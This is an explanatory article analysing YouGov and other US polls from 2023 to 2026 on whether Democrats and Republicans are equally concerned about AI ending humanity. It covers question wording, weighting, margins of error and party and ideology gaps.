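# YouGov polls on whether Democrats and Republicans worry equally about AI ending humanity

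## The 2023 YouGov polls behind the claim

YouGov, an online polling company, has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that artificial intelligence will cause the end of the human race. In the first polls, a little under half said they were at least somewhat concerned, and Democrats and Republicans seemed to answer much alike. The claim that the two parties worry equally about AI ending humanity comes from these early polls. It should be dated to 2023, because by September 2026 YouGov reported a wide gap between liberals and conservatives.

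The claim is based on three YouGov polls from 2023. YouGov ran two for itself in April, a very large one on 3 April and a smaller, redesigned one on 7–11 April. In July it ran the third for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that argues for slowing AI down. The party percentages the press reported, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, come from the AIPI poll, which used a different question from the April polls.

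### Sampling, weighting and crosstabs

YouGov picks respondents from a panel of people who signed up to take surveys, using a method called sample matching. For the poll of 7–11 April, it drew a random sample of people, with the right mix of gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey. It then used the answers of panel members who resembled those people. Pollsters using this method can collect more interviews than they keep. When YouGov surveyed Americans about AI in 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford University, it collected 2,387 responses and kept 2,000 after matching, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls.

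YouGov then weighted the responses, adjusting how much each person's answer counted. The weights made the sample match the country on most of the same traits, and also on turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election and on whether people call themselves Democrats, Republicans or Independents. For party, YouGov used the last answer each member had given before 15 March 2022, and weighted the sample to 33% Democratic and 28% Republican. Using older answers keeps the sample's partisan make-up from shifting with the week's news.

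Uneven weights make a poll less precise. In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), a poll of 1,000 people from later the same month with the same weighting scheme, the weights ran from 0.17 to 5.72, so one respondent could count more than thirty times as much as another. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error (the range within which sampling chance alone could plausibly move a result) of about 3.1 points. The usual correction multiplies this by the square root of one plus the variance of the weights. The weights in YouGov's poll had a standard deviation of 0.462, which gives a factor of 1.10 and the ±3.4 points that YouGov printed.

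That figure applies to the topline, the result for everyone surveyed. The claim about the parties is based on a crosstab, a table that splits the same answers by group, and each group has fewer people. A poll of 1,000 with YouGov's party targets has roughly 330 Democrats and 280 Republicans. On a question that divides people about evenly, each party's percentage then has a margin of error of around six points, and the difference between the two parties has a margin of nearly nine. A poll of this size might well show the parties level even if they were eight points apart in the population.

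Weighting cannot correct for a trait, such as familiarity with AI, for which the pollster has no target. In April 2023, 37% of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. If people who sign up for online surveys use these tools more than others of the same age and education, YouGov's overall figures for concern are probably somewhat too high.

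### 20,810 adults on 3 April

On 3 April YouGov asked 20,810 US adults three questions. More than a thousand technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems, and the letter was in the news.

YouGov first asked whether AI was likely to overtake human intelligence. According to AI Impacts, 57% thought this was likely to happen eventually, 6% thought it had already happened and 23% thought it was unlikely. YouGov then described the letter calling for a pause, quoted its phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether respondents supported or opposed the pause; 69% supported it and 13% opposed it. After these two questions, YouGov asked, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will ..."

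YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 19% of respondents were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned, 17% not at all concerned and 13% not sure. The concerned share, which combines the first two answers, is 46%. More than half of that share is only "somewhat concerned", which is easy to forget when a headline describes the full 46% as people who fear extinction.

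One early reader of the crosstabs posted a summary online that reported no meaningful difference by party, region or gender. The reader judged by eye and ran no statistical test, but this matters less than it would in most polls because the sample was so large. If the party shares were close to YouGov's usual targets, it included about 6,900 Democrats and 5,800 Republicans, and chance alone would move the difference between them by only about two points. A large gap would have been hard to miss, but a gap of three or four points could have been statistically significant and still seemed negligible to someone skimming the table. The summary is therefore fair evidence that the parties were close, but weaker evidence that they were equal.

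### The redesign of 7–11 April

The obvious complaint was that YouGov had primed respondents, who had just thought about machines outsmarting them and read that technology leaders feared for humanity. They then had to say how concerned they were about an outcome that some may have thought impossible. YouGov responded to criticism from social media and the press by asking again within days, this time polling 1,000 adult citizens.

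In this poll, YouGov dropped the question about superhuman intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction question, so that nobody had read about "profound risks" before answering. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. It then asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and asked about concern only if people had not answered "impossible". AI was one of nine possible causes on the list, which was drawn partly from a previous poll in which people had named causes in their own words. A more minor change was that YouGov surveyed adult citizens rather than all adults.

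The share who were concerned was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. One in ten said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. They were not asked the follow-up question about concern, but the 46% was calculated with them included. Of those who were asked, about 51% were concerned.

Both polls found 46% concerned, but AI Impacts records a difference in the other answers. The share who were not concerned rose from 40% in the 3 April poll to 47% in the redesigned one, which presumably includes people who answered "impossible", while the undecided share fell by about half. The new design seems to have made it easier for doubters to express their view without reducing the share who were concerned.

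This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the first question order did not produce the 46%. YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have offset each other. Removing the alarming preamble should lower concern, while starting with the end of humanity and then going through nuclear war and pandemics could well raise it. A net change of two or three points would also have been too small to detect in a sample of 1,000.

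YouGov tested the wording of its question about the pause by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, which included the letter and its fears, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. With a version that added the critics' case, the figures were 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But the original wording had drawn 69% support on 3 April, eight points more than it drew a week later in the experiment, where it came at the end of a different questionnaire. Time, context and the smaller sample may each explain part of that drop, which is larger than any difference among the three wordings. YouGov never ran a randomized test like this on the extinction question.

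The list of nine causes gives the AI figure some scale.

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI came fifth of the nine causes. Aliens came last, but a quarter of American citizens still said they were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would wipe out humanity. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some people evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost anything a pollster names, and any reading of the 46% has to allow for them.

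Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Much of this gap had little to do with AI, since 62% and 29% of the same groups were concerned about human extinction from any cause. Younger adults lean Democratic, so if equal shares of both parties were concerned overall, Republicans were probably a little more concerned than Democrats of the same age.

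### The AIPI poll and its 76%

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online for AIPI from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. AIPI published the first results in the second week of August, when it announced its founding. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans.

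The 76% that AIPI reported as a belief is the total of all voters who expressed any degree of concern. AI Impacts records that, when asked about AI as a "threat to the existence of the human race", 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. AIPI's release also gives two figures for the share who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in the subheading and 86% in the list of findings. It reports 72% for slowing AI down and 8% for speeding it up, while AI Impacts lists 72% and 12%, with the 8% belonging to a separate question.

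YouGov found 46% of adults concerned in April 2023 and 76% in July. Alarm about AI may have grown in between, but differences in the answer options could explain most of the rise. In April, people could choose between two grades of concern and two of unconcern. The July poll for AIPI offered three grades of concern and only one of unconcern, "not at all", according to AI Impacts. Someone mildly sceptical, who would have said "not very concerned" in April, had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all" in July. That group was 23% of adults on 3 April. If they had all chosen "somewhat", the share concerned would have risen from 46% to 69% without any change in opinion.

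AIPI's question also described a milder event, since something can pose a threat to the human race without ending it, and "eventually" sets no time limit. In a January telephone poll, Monmouth University (2023) had asked about intelligent machines that could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence, and 55% were at least somewhat worried. That was nine points above YouGov's April figure, and the wording of the event may explain some of the difference. AIPI also surveyed voters, while YouGov had surveyed adults and then adult citizens. Voters are older on average, which should have made them less concerned, judging by YouGov's April results.

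The AIPI result is a three-point Republican lead in a small sample. If each party had about 350 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is between six and seven points. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a nine-point Republican lead to a three-point Democratic lead, including no gap. It mostly rules out a large Democratic lead in July 2023.

News outlets soon began to describe and credit the figures differently. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* kept AIPI's phrasing, that voters in both parties thought AI could eventually pose a threat. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* described voters as "worried", which was closer to the actual answer scale. By 10 August, *Poll*, on the website of the Miami radio station WIOD, credited the numbers to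 YouGov without mentioning AIPI. A reader there could reasonably have supposed that YouGov had asked its own extinction question and found that three-quarters of each party were afraid.

### What people mean by "concerned"

Later in April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that does its own polling, pointed out that people asked how concerned they are about AI ending humanity might be reporting how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. For example, someone who thinks the chance of AI killing everyone is one in a hundred thousand, but that it would be the worst thing that could ever happen, might answer "very" because the outcome is so terrible, or "not at all" because they don't expect it.

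Rethink Priorities then asked about worry and probability separately, in a survey of 2,444 US adults adjusted to match the population. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov, whose question set no time limit, had found that 44% considered extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

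In YouGov's own poll of 7–11 April, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, so perceived likelihood and concern can differ widely. Presumably many believers expect such an end and don't dread it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% likely and 46% concerned, which is weak evidence against the idea that the concerned were mostly reacting to how bad it would be. But the people who thought it likely may not be the same people who were concerned.

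People also report more concern when a poll names a cause. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about specific causes, and 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone who fears extinction from a specific cause should also fear extinction in general, so the general figure should be at least as high as the others. YouGov acknowledged this and attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the broader event that contains it. The gap is 23 points for nuclear weapons but only three for AI, which could be noise.

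Estimates of the probability of extinction also vary between surveys. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compared two surveys from that year. The median American put the chance of extinction from AI over the coming century or so at 1% in one survey and 15% in the other. The survey with the 1% median offered six answers, of which 1% was the third-lowest. AI Impacts judged such results "striking but misleading".

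YouGov's redesigned poll of 7–11 April addresses fairly well the complaints that the preamble was alarming and that respondents had no way to call the whole idea impossible. It doesn't resolve the double meaning of "concerned", because YouGov kept the word, or the question of who joins an opt-in panel, because YouGov used the same panel.

Most of these faults distort the level of worry but leave the party gap, the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one, roughly intact. For example, a leading question that adds five points to both parties' percentages doesn't change the gap. The comparison suffers only when a fault affects the two parties differently. The word "concerned" could do that if more Republicans used it to mean that extinction was likely and more Democrats used it to mean that extinction would be terrible, because similar percentages would then hide different opinions. Adding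 "very" to "somewhat" could also hide a difference in intensity. Rethink Priorities did find a small difference when it asked about the single most likely cause of extinction, with an estimated 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans choosing AI. But Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, and some of the Republicans who didn't choose it seem to have chosen AI instead, so the gap may reflect views on climate change more than views on AI.

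Many respondents in April 2023 may have had no opinion to report, which is a more serious problem for the party comparison. Rethink Priorities warned that the subject was probably new to most people and that polls on it could be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot. Without a well-known position from their party's politicians to follow, people who make up an answer have little reason to divide along party lines. Such a poll would produce equal percentages whether or not the two parties had the same worries.

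## The same question by party from 2023 to 2026

If many people answered in April 2023 without a settled opinion, later polls better test whether the parties agree, because by then Americans had used AI more and heard politicians argue about it. YouGov repeated the extinction question at least six times between November 2023 and April 2026. In September 2026 it published another result, this time comparing liberals with conservatives.

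| Interviews | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Concerned share | By group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% | – |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 24% | 39% | – |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% | Democrats 38%, Independents 38%, Republicans 35% |
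| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% | Democrats 52%, Independents 38%, Republicans 48% |
| Published September 2026 | – | – | – | – | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

Concern fell for about a year and a half and then rose again. YouGov (2023) found it three points lower in November than in April, and YouGov (2024) found it down another four points the following March. It was lowest, at 36%, in the poll that ended in early December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article on a marketing trade site. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned. By the end of June, YouGov (2025) found that overall concern was back up to 43%.

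The fall from 46% to 36% and the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in April 2026 are both too large to put down to chance. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 may be due to chance, since two polls of this size can differ by five or six points through sampling alone.

The polls differed in who was asked, how the question was worded and where it appeared. YouGov asked all adults on 3 April and 20 November 2023 and adult citizens in most of the other polls, and it later changed "AI" to "artificial intelligence (AI)". In March 2025 the question came last of the ten AI questions that YouGov published, after people had rated their concern about fifteen other harms. In April 2026 it came last of thirty, after questions about AI consciousness and about whether to trust the military's leaders or its AI systems with decisions about deadly force. A long list of dangers may well raise the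 share of people who say they are concerned, so a few points of the recovery could come from the questionnaire.

The change in the samples' partisan make-up explains almost none of the change in the overall result. By April 2026, YouGov's weighting targets had moved to 31% Democratic and 33% Republican. Applied to that poll's party percentages, the shift in targets since April 2023 changes the overall result by about 0.2 percentage points.

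### Two crosstabs

YouGov's articles about the March 2024 and June 2025 polls give no party figures, so the party comparison after 2023 depends mostly on the crosstabs in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026).

| Answer | Dem. March 2025 | Ind. March 2025 | Rep. March 2025 | Dem. April 2026 | Ind. April 2026 | Rep. April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 12% | 16% | 14% | 21% | 15% | 18% |
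| Somewhat concerned | 26% | 22% | 21% | 31% | 23% | 30% |
| Not very concerned | 32% | 23% | 26% | 24% | 23% | 18% |
| Not at all concerned | 16% | 20% | 29% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| Not sure | 15% | 19% | 10% | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| People asked | 390 | 430 | 310 | 362 | 427 | 309 |

In March 2025, 38% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were concerned, including 12% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans who were very concerned. The parties differed much more among people who were not concerned. Twice as many of these Democrats chose "not very concerned" as "not at all concerned", while slightly more than half of these Republicans chose "not at all concerned". The concerned share alone doesn't show this difference because it doesn't separate the two answers.

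By April 2026 concern had risen by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, but had not changed among Independents. The party gap was now four points, much of it because more Republicans (17%) than Democrats (12%) were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned.

### How large a gap these polls could detect

YouGov prints one margin of error for the whole sample, ±4 points in March 2025 and ±3.8 in April 2026. The party gap has a much larger one, which anybody can work out from the published numbers in two steps. A margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a group of n people within a sample of N has a margin √(N/n) times the overall one. The margin on the difference between two separate groups is then the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Together, with M for the overall margin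 and n_D and n_R for the numbers of Democrats and Republicans, these steps give:

```
margin on the party gap = M × √(N/n_D + N/n_R)

March 2025:  4.0 × √(1,132/390 + 1,132/310) = 10.2 points
April 2026:  3.8 × √(1,099/362 + 1,099/309) =  9.8 points
```

The formula assumes that percentages are near 50%, where the margin of error is widest, and that the weights are about equally uneven in both parties. Using the actual percentages of people who were concerned lowers the March 2025 margin of error slightly, to just under ten points.

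AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, does publish margins of error for each party, which give a rough check on the size of these numbers. Its February 2026 poll of 1,156 adults had margins of ±6.0 points for 524 Democrats and ±6.1 for 406 Republicans, which combine to ±8.6 for the difference between the parties. AP-NORC's party groups are larger than YouGov's because they include people who lean towards a party without fully identifying with it.

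Uneven weighting is the other reason YouGov's margins of error are so wide. In March 2025 the weights ran from 0.052 to 6.062 and had a standard deviation of 0.921, roughly double the April 2023 figure. By the same correction as before, the 1,132 people interviewed gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 610.

With a margin of about ten points, the three-point gap of March 2025 is consistent with anything from a seven-point Republican lead to a thirteen-point Democratic lead. The four-point gap of April 2026 is consistent with anything from a six-point lead for the party that was behind to a fourteen-point lead for the party that was ahead. YouGov therefore detected no difference between the parties in either poll, but this does not show that they were equally concerned. A poll like this would miss a real four-point gap about seven times out of eight and a ten-point gap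 about half the time.

Averaging the two polls does not help much. Democrats come out three and a half points ahead, with a margin of about seven.

The poll YouGov ran on 3 April 2023 was much larger than any of the later ones, and large enough to detect a party gap of two or three points. It is therefore the best evidence that the parties were close, but also the oldest. YouGov would need to interview nearly 7,000 people to reduce the margin of error on the party gap to four points, if the weights were as uneven as in 2025 and 2026.

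### The Republicans who were not worried at all

In March 2025, 16% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans were "not at all concerned." The same calculation gives a different result here, because the 13-point difference is well outside its margin of error of about 8.5 points. Percentages this far from 50% have smaller margins of error. If the parties did not differ in the population, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand.

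This is the largest of the five differences in the crosstab, and the largest of five will often look impressive by chance. Multiplying the probability by five to account for this still leaves it under 2%. The split by 2024 vote is in the same direction, with 18% of Harris voters and 28% of Trump voters not at all concerned, but it adds little independent support because these are largely the same people.

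The March 2025 poll shows a real party difference, although not a detectable one in the share who are concerned, the number people usually quote. This difference could matter more than the concerned share in a campaign to build support for AI regulation, because a voter who is "not very concerned" may go along with a precaution that one who is "not at all concerned" might consider a waste of money. YouGov did not test whether those answers predict people's views on such precautions.

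The difference had shrunk to five points by April 2026, with 12% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans not at all concerned. That is within its margin of error of about seven points. The drop from 13 points to five is also within its margin of error, about eleven points. Republicans may have become less dismissive, or the difference may have held steady at eight or nine points, with the first poll overestimating it and the second underestimating it.

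### Independents and the young

In April 2026, the clearest divide was between Independents and people who identified with either party. Independents were 14 points less concerned than Democrats, with a margin of error of about nine points, and ten points less concerned than Republicans, which only just exceeds the margin of error for that gap. More Independents were unsure, but that explains only part of the difference, since 49% of those who gave an opinion were concerned, still well below the figure for either party. This pattern did not appear in March 2025, so it may not last.

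Concern changed more by age than by party. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people 65 and over. In March 2025, 27% of the younger group and 35% of the older group were concerned, and in April 2026 the shares were 43% and 44%. Differences in questionnaire design can hardly explain the 33-point fall among the young between 2023 and 2025. Each age group has fewer than 300 people in these polls, so the exact numbers are imprecise, but the large age gap of 2023 had disappeared.

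By 2026, equal concern in the two parties no longer meant that Republicans were more worried than Democrats of the same age. The parties still had similar shares of concerned people, but who those people were had changed considerably.

### Liberals and conservatives in September 2026

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, compares ideological groups. Between 2023 and the new poll, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

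A 17-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. In a sample of YouGov's usual size of about 1,100, with about as many liberals and conservatives as there were Democrats and Republicans in April, the margin of error for the gap would again be about ten points. Even if the samples at both ends of the comparison were about that size, the 20-point shift since 2023 would also exceed its margin of error, which would be around 14 points.

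Conservatives' concern probably changed between 2023 and 2026, even though it was about the same at both ends of that period. The overall share of people concerned dropped to 36% in late 2024, and the share among Republicans was 35% in March 2025 and 48% a year later. If conservatives moved roughly as Republicans did, their concern fell by about ten points and then recovered, which YouGov's comparison of 2023 with 2026 doesn't show. Liberals' concern would also have recovered, then risen above its 2023 level.

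The 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives, not between Democrats and Republicans. Party identification is the party people say they belong to, while ideology is how they describe their own views. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, and some Independents are liberal while others are conservative. Comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out moderates, whom a party comparison includes on both sides.

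The gap between parties can be smaller than the gap between ideologies, as an example with made-up but roughly realistic numbers shows. Suppose that 60% of Democrats are liberal, 35% moderate and 5% conservative, and that 75% of Republicans are conservative, 20% moderate and 5% liberal. Suppose also that ideology alone decides who is concerned: 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives, as YouGov found, and half of moderates. About 56% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans would then be concerned, so the 17-point ideological gap would become a ten-point party gap. The party gap would be larger if moderate Democrats worried more than moderate Republicans.

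Concern among liberals could also rise without anyone changing their mind about AI, if Democrats who were already worried began calling themselves liberal instead of moderate. YouGov's weighting guards against this kind of shift in party labels, but YouGov did not weight its April 2026 poll by ideology. Relabelling could account for some of the 19-point rise among liberals, but it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

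The April and September results do not contradict each other, because a ten-point party gap is well within the range the April poll allows. Liberals may have diverged from other respondents over the summer, or already by spring. YouGov's April crosstabs cannot settle the timing because they split the answers by party and by 2024 vote but not by ideology. A YouGov question from early 2026 hints at the earlier date. It asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

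An accurate version of the claim now needs to give a date and name the groups being compared. Between April 2023 and April 2026, YouGov found no clear difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who were concerned, though only its first poll was large enough to rule out a moderate one. The September result makes the 2023 claim hard to repeat in the present tense, even though it was broken down by ideology rather than party. Most liberals who identify with a party are Democrats, so a 19-point rise among liberals would be expected to raise the Democratic figure too. The same month, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", though that question covers far more than extinction.

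## Other questions and other pollsters

In April 2026 the party gap on YouGov's extinction question was four points. Five months later YouGov found a gap of 24 points when it asked how serious the risks of AI are. Opinions may have changed over the summer, but the two questions are also about different things. Polls with other questions about AI have found anything from slightly more worry among Republicans to much more among Democrats.

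### Choosing the likeliest causes of extinction

On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of eleven dangers and asked which were "the most likely to cause human extinction". People could choose up to three. Overall, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", which came fifth. These are the party figures for the main answers:

| Cause | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
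|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Religious apocalypse | 5% | 11% | 19% |
| People asked | 406 | 436 | 286 |

Republicans were six points more likely than Democrats to choose AI. The margin of error on that gap is about seven points, so it could be due to chance. However, Rethink Priorities found a smaller difference in the same direction in 2023.

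The limit of three choices may have produced the Republican lead. Someone who considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely than AI to end humanity has no choice left for AI, however much AI worries them. Over half of Democrats chose climate change, compared with about one in eight Republicans. This explanation is an inference, because YouGov did not ask people what they would have chosen without climate change on the list.

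The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much listing climate change could have affected the gap between the parties. Per 100 respondents, Democrats made about 220 choices, including 56 for climate change, and Republicans made about 197, including 12 for climate change. If climate change had not been listed and those choices had gone to the other causes in proportion to their popularity, AI would have risen from 12% to 16% among Democrats and from 18% to 19% among Republicans, halving the gap to three points.

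Two details suggest that crowding out is not the whole explanation. Democrats who named any cause used only about two and a half of their three choices on average, so many who chose climate change could also have chosen AI. Independents chose climate change nearly three times as often as Republicans did, but the two groups chose AI equally often. The samples are too small for either detail to be decisive. The safest reading is that Republicans rank AI a little higher among possible causes of extinction, which could be true even if both parties are equally concerned about it.

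### "A technology" and "very serious" risks

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Overall, 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. If the parties made up their usual shares of the sample, the margin of error on the nine-point gap is about eight points, so the difference is probably real but barely exceeds the margin.

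As in April 2023, people reported more concern about a named cause than about the broader event. When YouGov asked about AI a month later, the share of people concerned was six points higher among Democrats and eleven points higher among Republicans. Naming AI may have raised concern more among Republicans, but the difference between the two increases is far too small to distinguish from chance.

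People asked only about "a technology" have to think of their own examples, and some presumably think of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. In the same survey, 77% of Republicans but 47% of Democrats trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly. For the US government, the figures were 50% and 29%. A Republican was president, which may have given Democrats another reason, largely unrelated to AI, to worry about dangerous technology.

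The widest gap comes from YouGov's poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September 2026, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Even if the sample was no larger than in April, the margin of error on the gap between Democrats and Republicans would be under ten points, so chance cannot account for the 24-point difference.

But people can call the risks of AI very serious because they expect to lose their jobs or think faked videos will ruin elections, without thinking about extinction. The figures also cover only people who chose the strongest description. In April, 21% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the strongest answer to the extinction question, "very concerned". Because the September question was about something broader, the gap doesn't by itself show that the parties now disagree about AI ending humanity.

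### Politico and Quinnipiac in September 2026

Days before the *Economist* poll, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online, for Politico, whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of those polled on 13–15 September thought it "almost certain" that it could, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total is 63%, reported in the news as about two-thirds. Among those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters.

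The published margin of error, ±2.2 points, is that of a simple random sample of this size and does not account for weighting. If Harris and Trump voters each made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the gap between them would be 5.4 points before accounting for weighting and perhaps seven after, which is still smaller than a ten-point gap.

Comparing voters by candidate is different from comparing people by party. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, about a quarter of Harris voters and a slightly larger share of Trump voters were Independents. If Independents who voted for different candidates think more alike than Democrats and Republicans do, a comparison by party would show a gap somewhat wider than ten points.

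Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the difference between Harris and Trump voters slight. That is fair by the standards of American politics, but it is the largest gap that any poll covered here found between Democratic and Republican groups on a question about AI destroying humanity. Landymore adds that the "almost certain" answer was equally common among both groups. If about 17% of each group gave it, the whole gap came from people who called the risk moderate or significant, 53% of Harris voters and 43% of Trump voters.

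Democrats and Republicans were level on the top answer in one of these September polls, that it was almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, but 24 points apart on the top answer in the other, that AI's risks were very serious. The polls were taken within about a week of each other, so opinion is unlikely to have moved that far between them. Public First and YouGov used different samples and grouped people differently, but most of the contrast is probably due to the questions.

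Results also depend on the lowest answer that a pollster counts as concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is less than half the share who saw at least a moderate risk in September. Alarm may have grown over the summer, but "moderate" is also a lower threshold than "likely", and the partisan difference in the Politico poll came from people who met the lower threshold but not the highest one.

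A third September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

The total is close to the 76% in AIPI's July 2023 poll, but Quinnipiac offered as many levels of unconcern as of concern, so the answer scale can't explain the result this time. The total may be high partly because only about 2% of people gave no opinion, far fewer than in YouGov's April poll. The wording was also milder than YouGov's, as AIPI's had been. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, so some of the 73% may have been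 thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

Even a topline of 73% leaves room for a wide gap between the parties. For example, if Republicans are 30% of adults, and 60% of them and 79% of everyone else gave that answer, the total would still be 73% despite the 19-point gap.

### The Annenberg and AIPI surveys

All the YouGov results come from its opt-in panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania uses a probability-based panel, whose members are randomly selected. This would make it a valuable check on YouGov, but neither of its 2026 surveys on AI included a question about extinction.

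The closest question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years will be positive or negative. Between 17 February and 20 March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact, in a survey of 1,330 adults. Between 16 June and 19 July, the figures were 41% and 36%, in a survey of 1,320. The margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 7.5 points, so both differences could be due to chance. The second survey is not independent confirmation of the first, because 1,241 people took part in both.

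Like AP-NORC's, Annenberg's party groups include Independents who lean towards a party. These people have weaker attachments and may pull the parties closer together.

The gaps were wider when Annenberg asked about particular areas of life. In the summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a 21-point difference. The difference was 16 points on jobs (66% and 50%) and nine on privacy (74% and 65%). The spring survey covered seven other areas, where the differences ranged from four points on medical research to 15 on the economy. Democrats were more pessimistic in all thirteen areas, and the median difference was 11 points.

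This pattern helps explain the *Economist* result. People asked about the risks of AI in general can answer with the environment or their job in mind, and Democrats are considerably more pessimistic about both. A question about extinction rules out most of those concerns. However, the pattern does not fully explain a 24-point gap, because no area in the Annenberg surveys had a gap that wide, and Annenberg's general question had a gap of only five to seven points.

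When the Annenberg Public Policy Center released the spring results, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" was striking. Views of Trump are much more polarized. In AIPI's June poll, 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved of his performance as president. Even the difference on the environment is modest compared with that 76-point gap.

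That same poll, AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), covered 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. It had no question about extinction either. Its closest item was a statement that, as AI grows more powerful, "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. 87% of Democrats agreed, as did 82% of Republicans and Independents, and 6% in each party disagreed.

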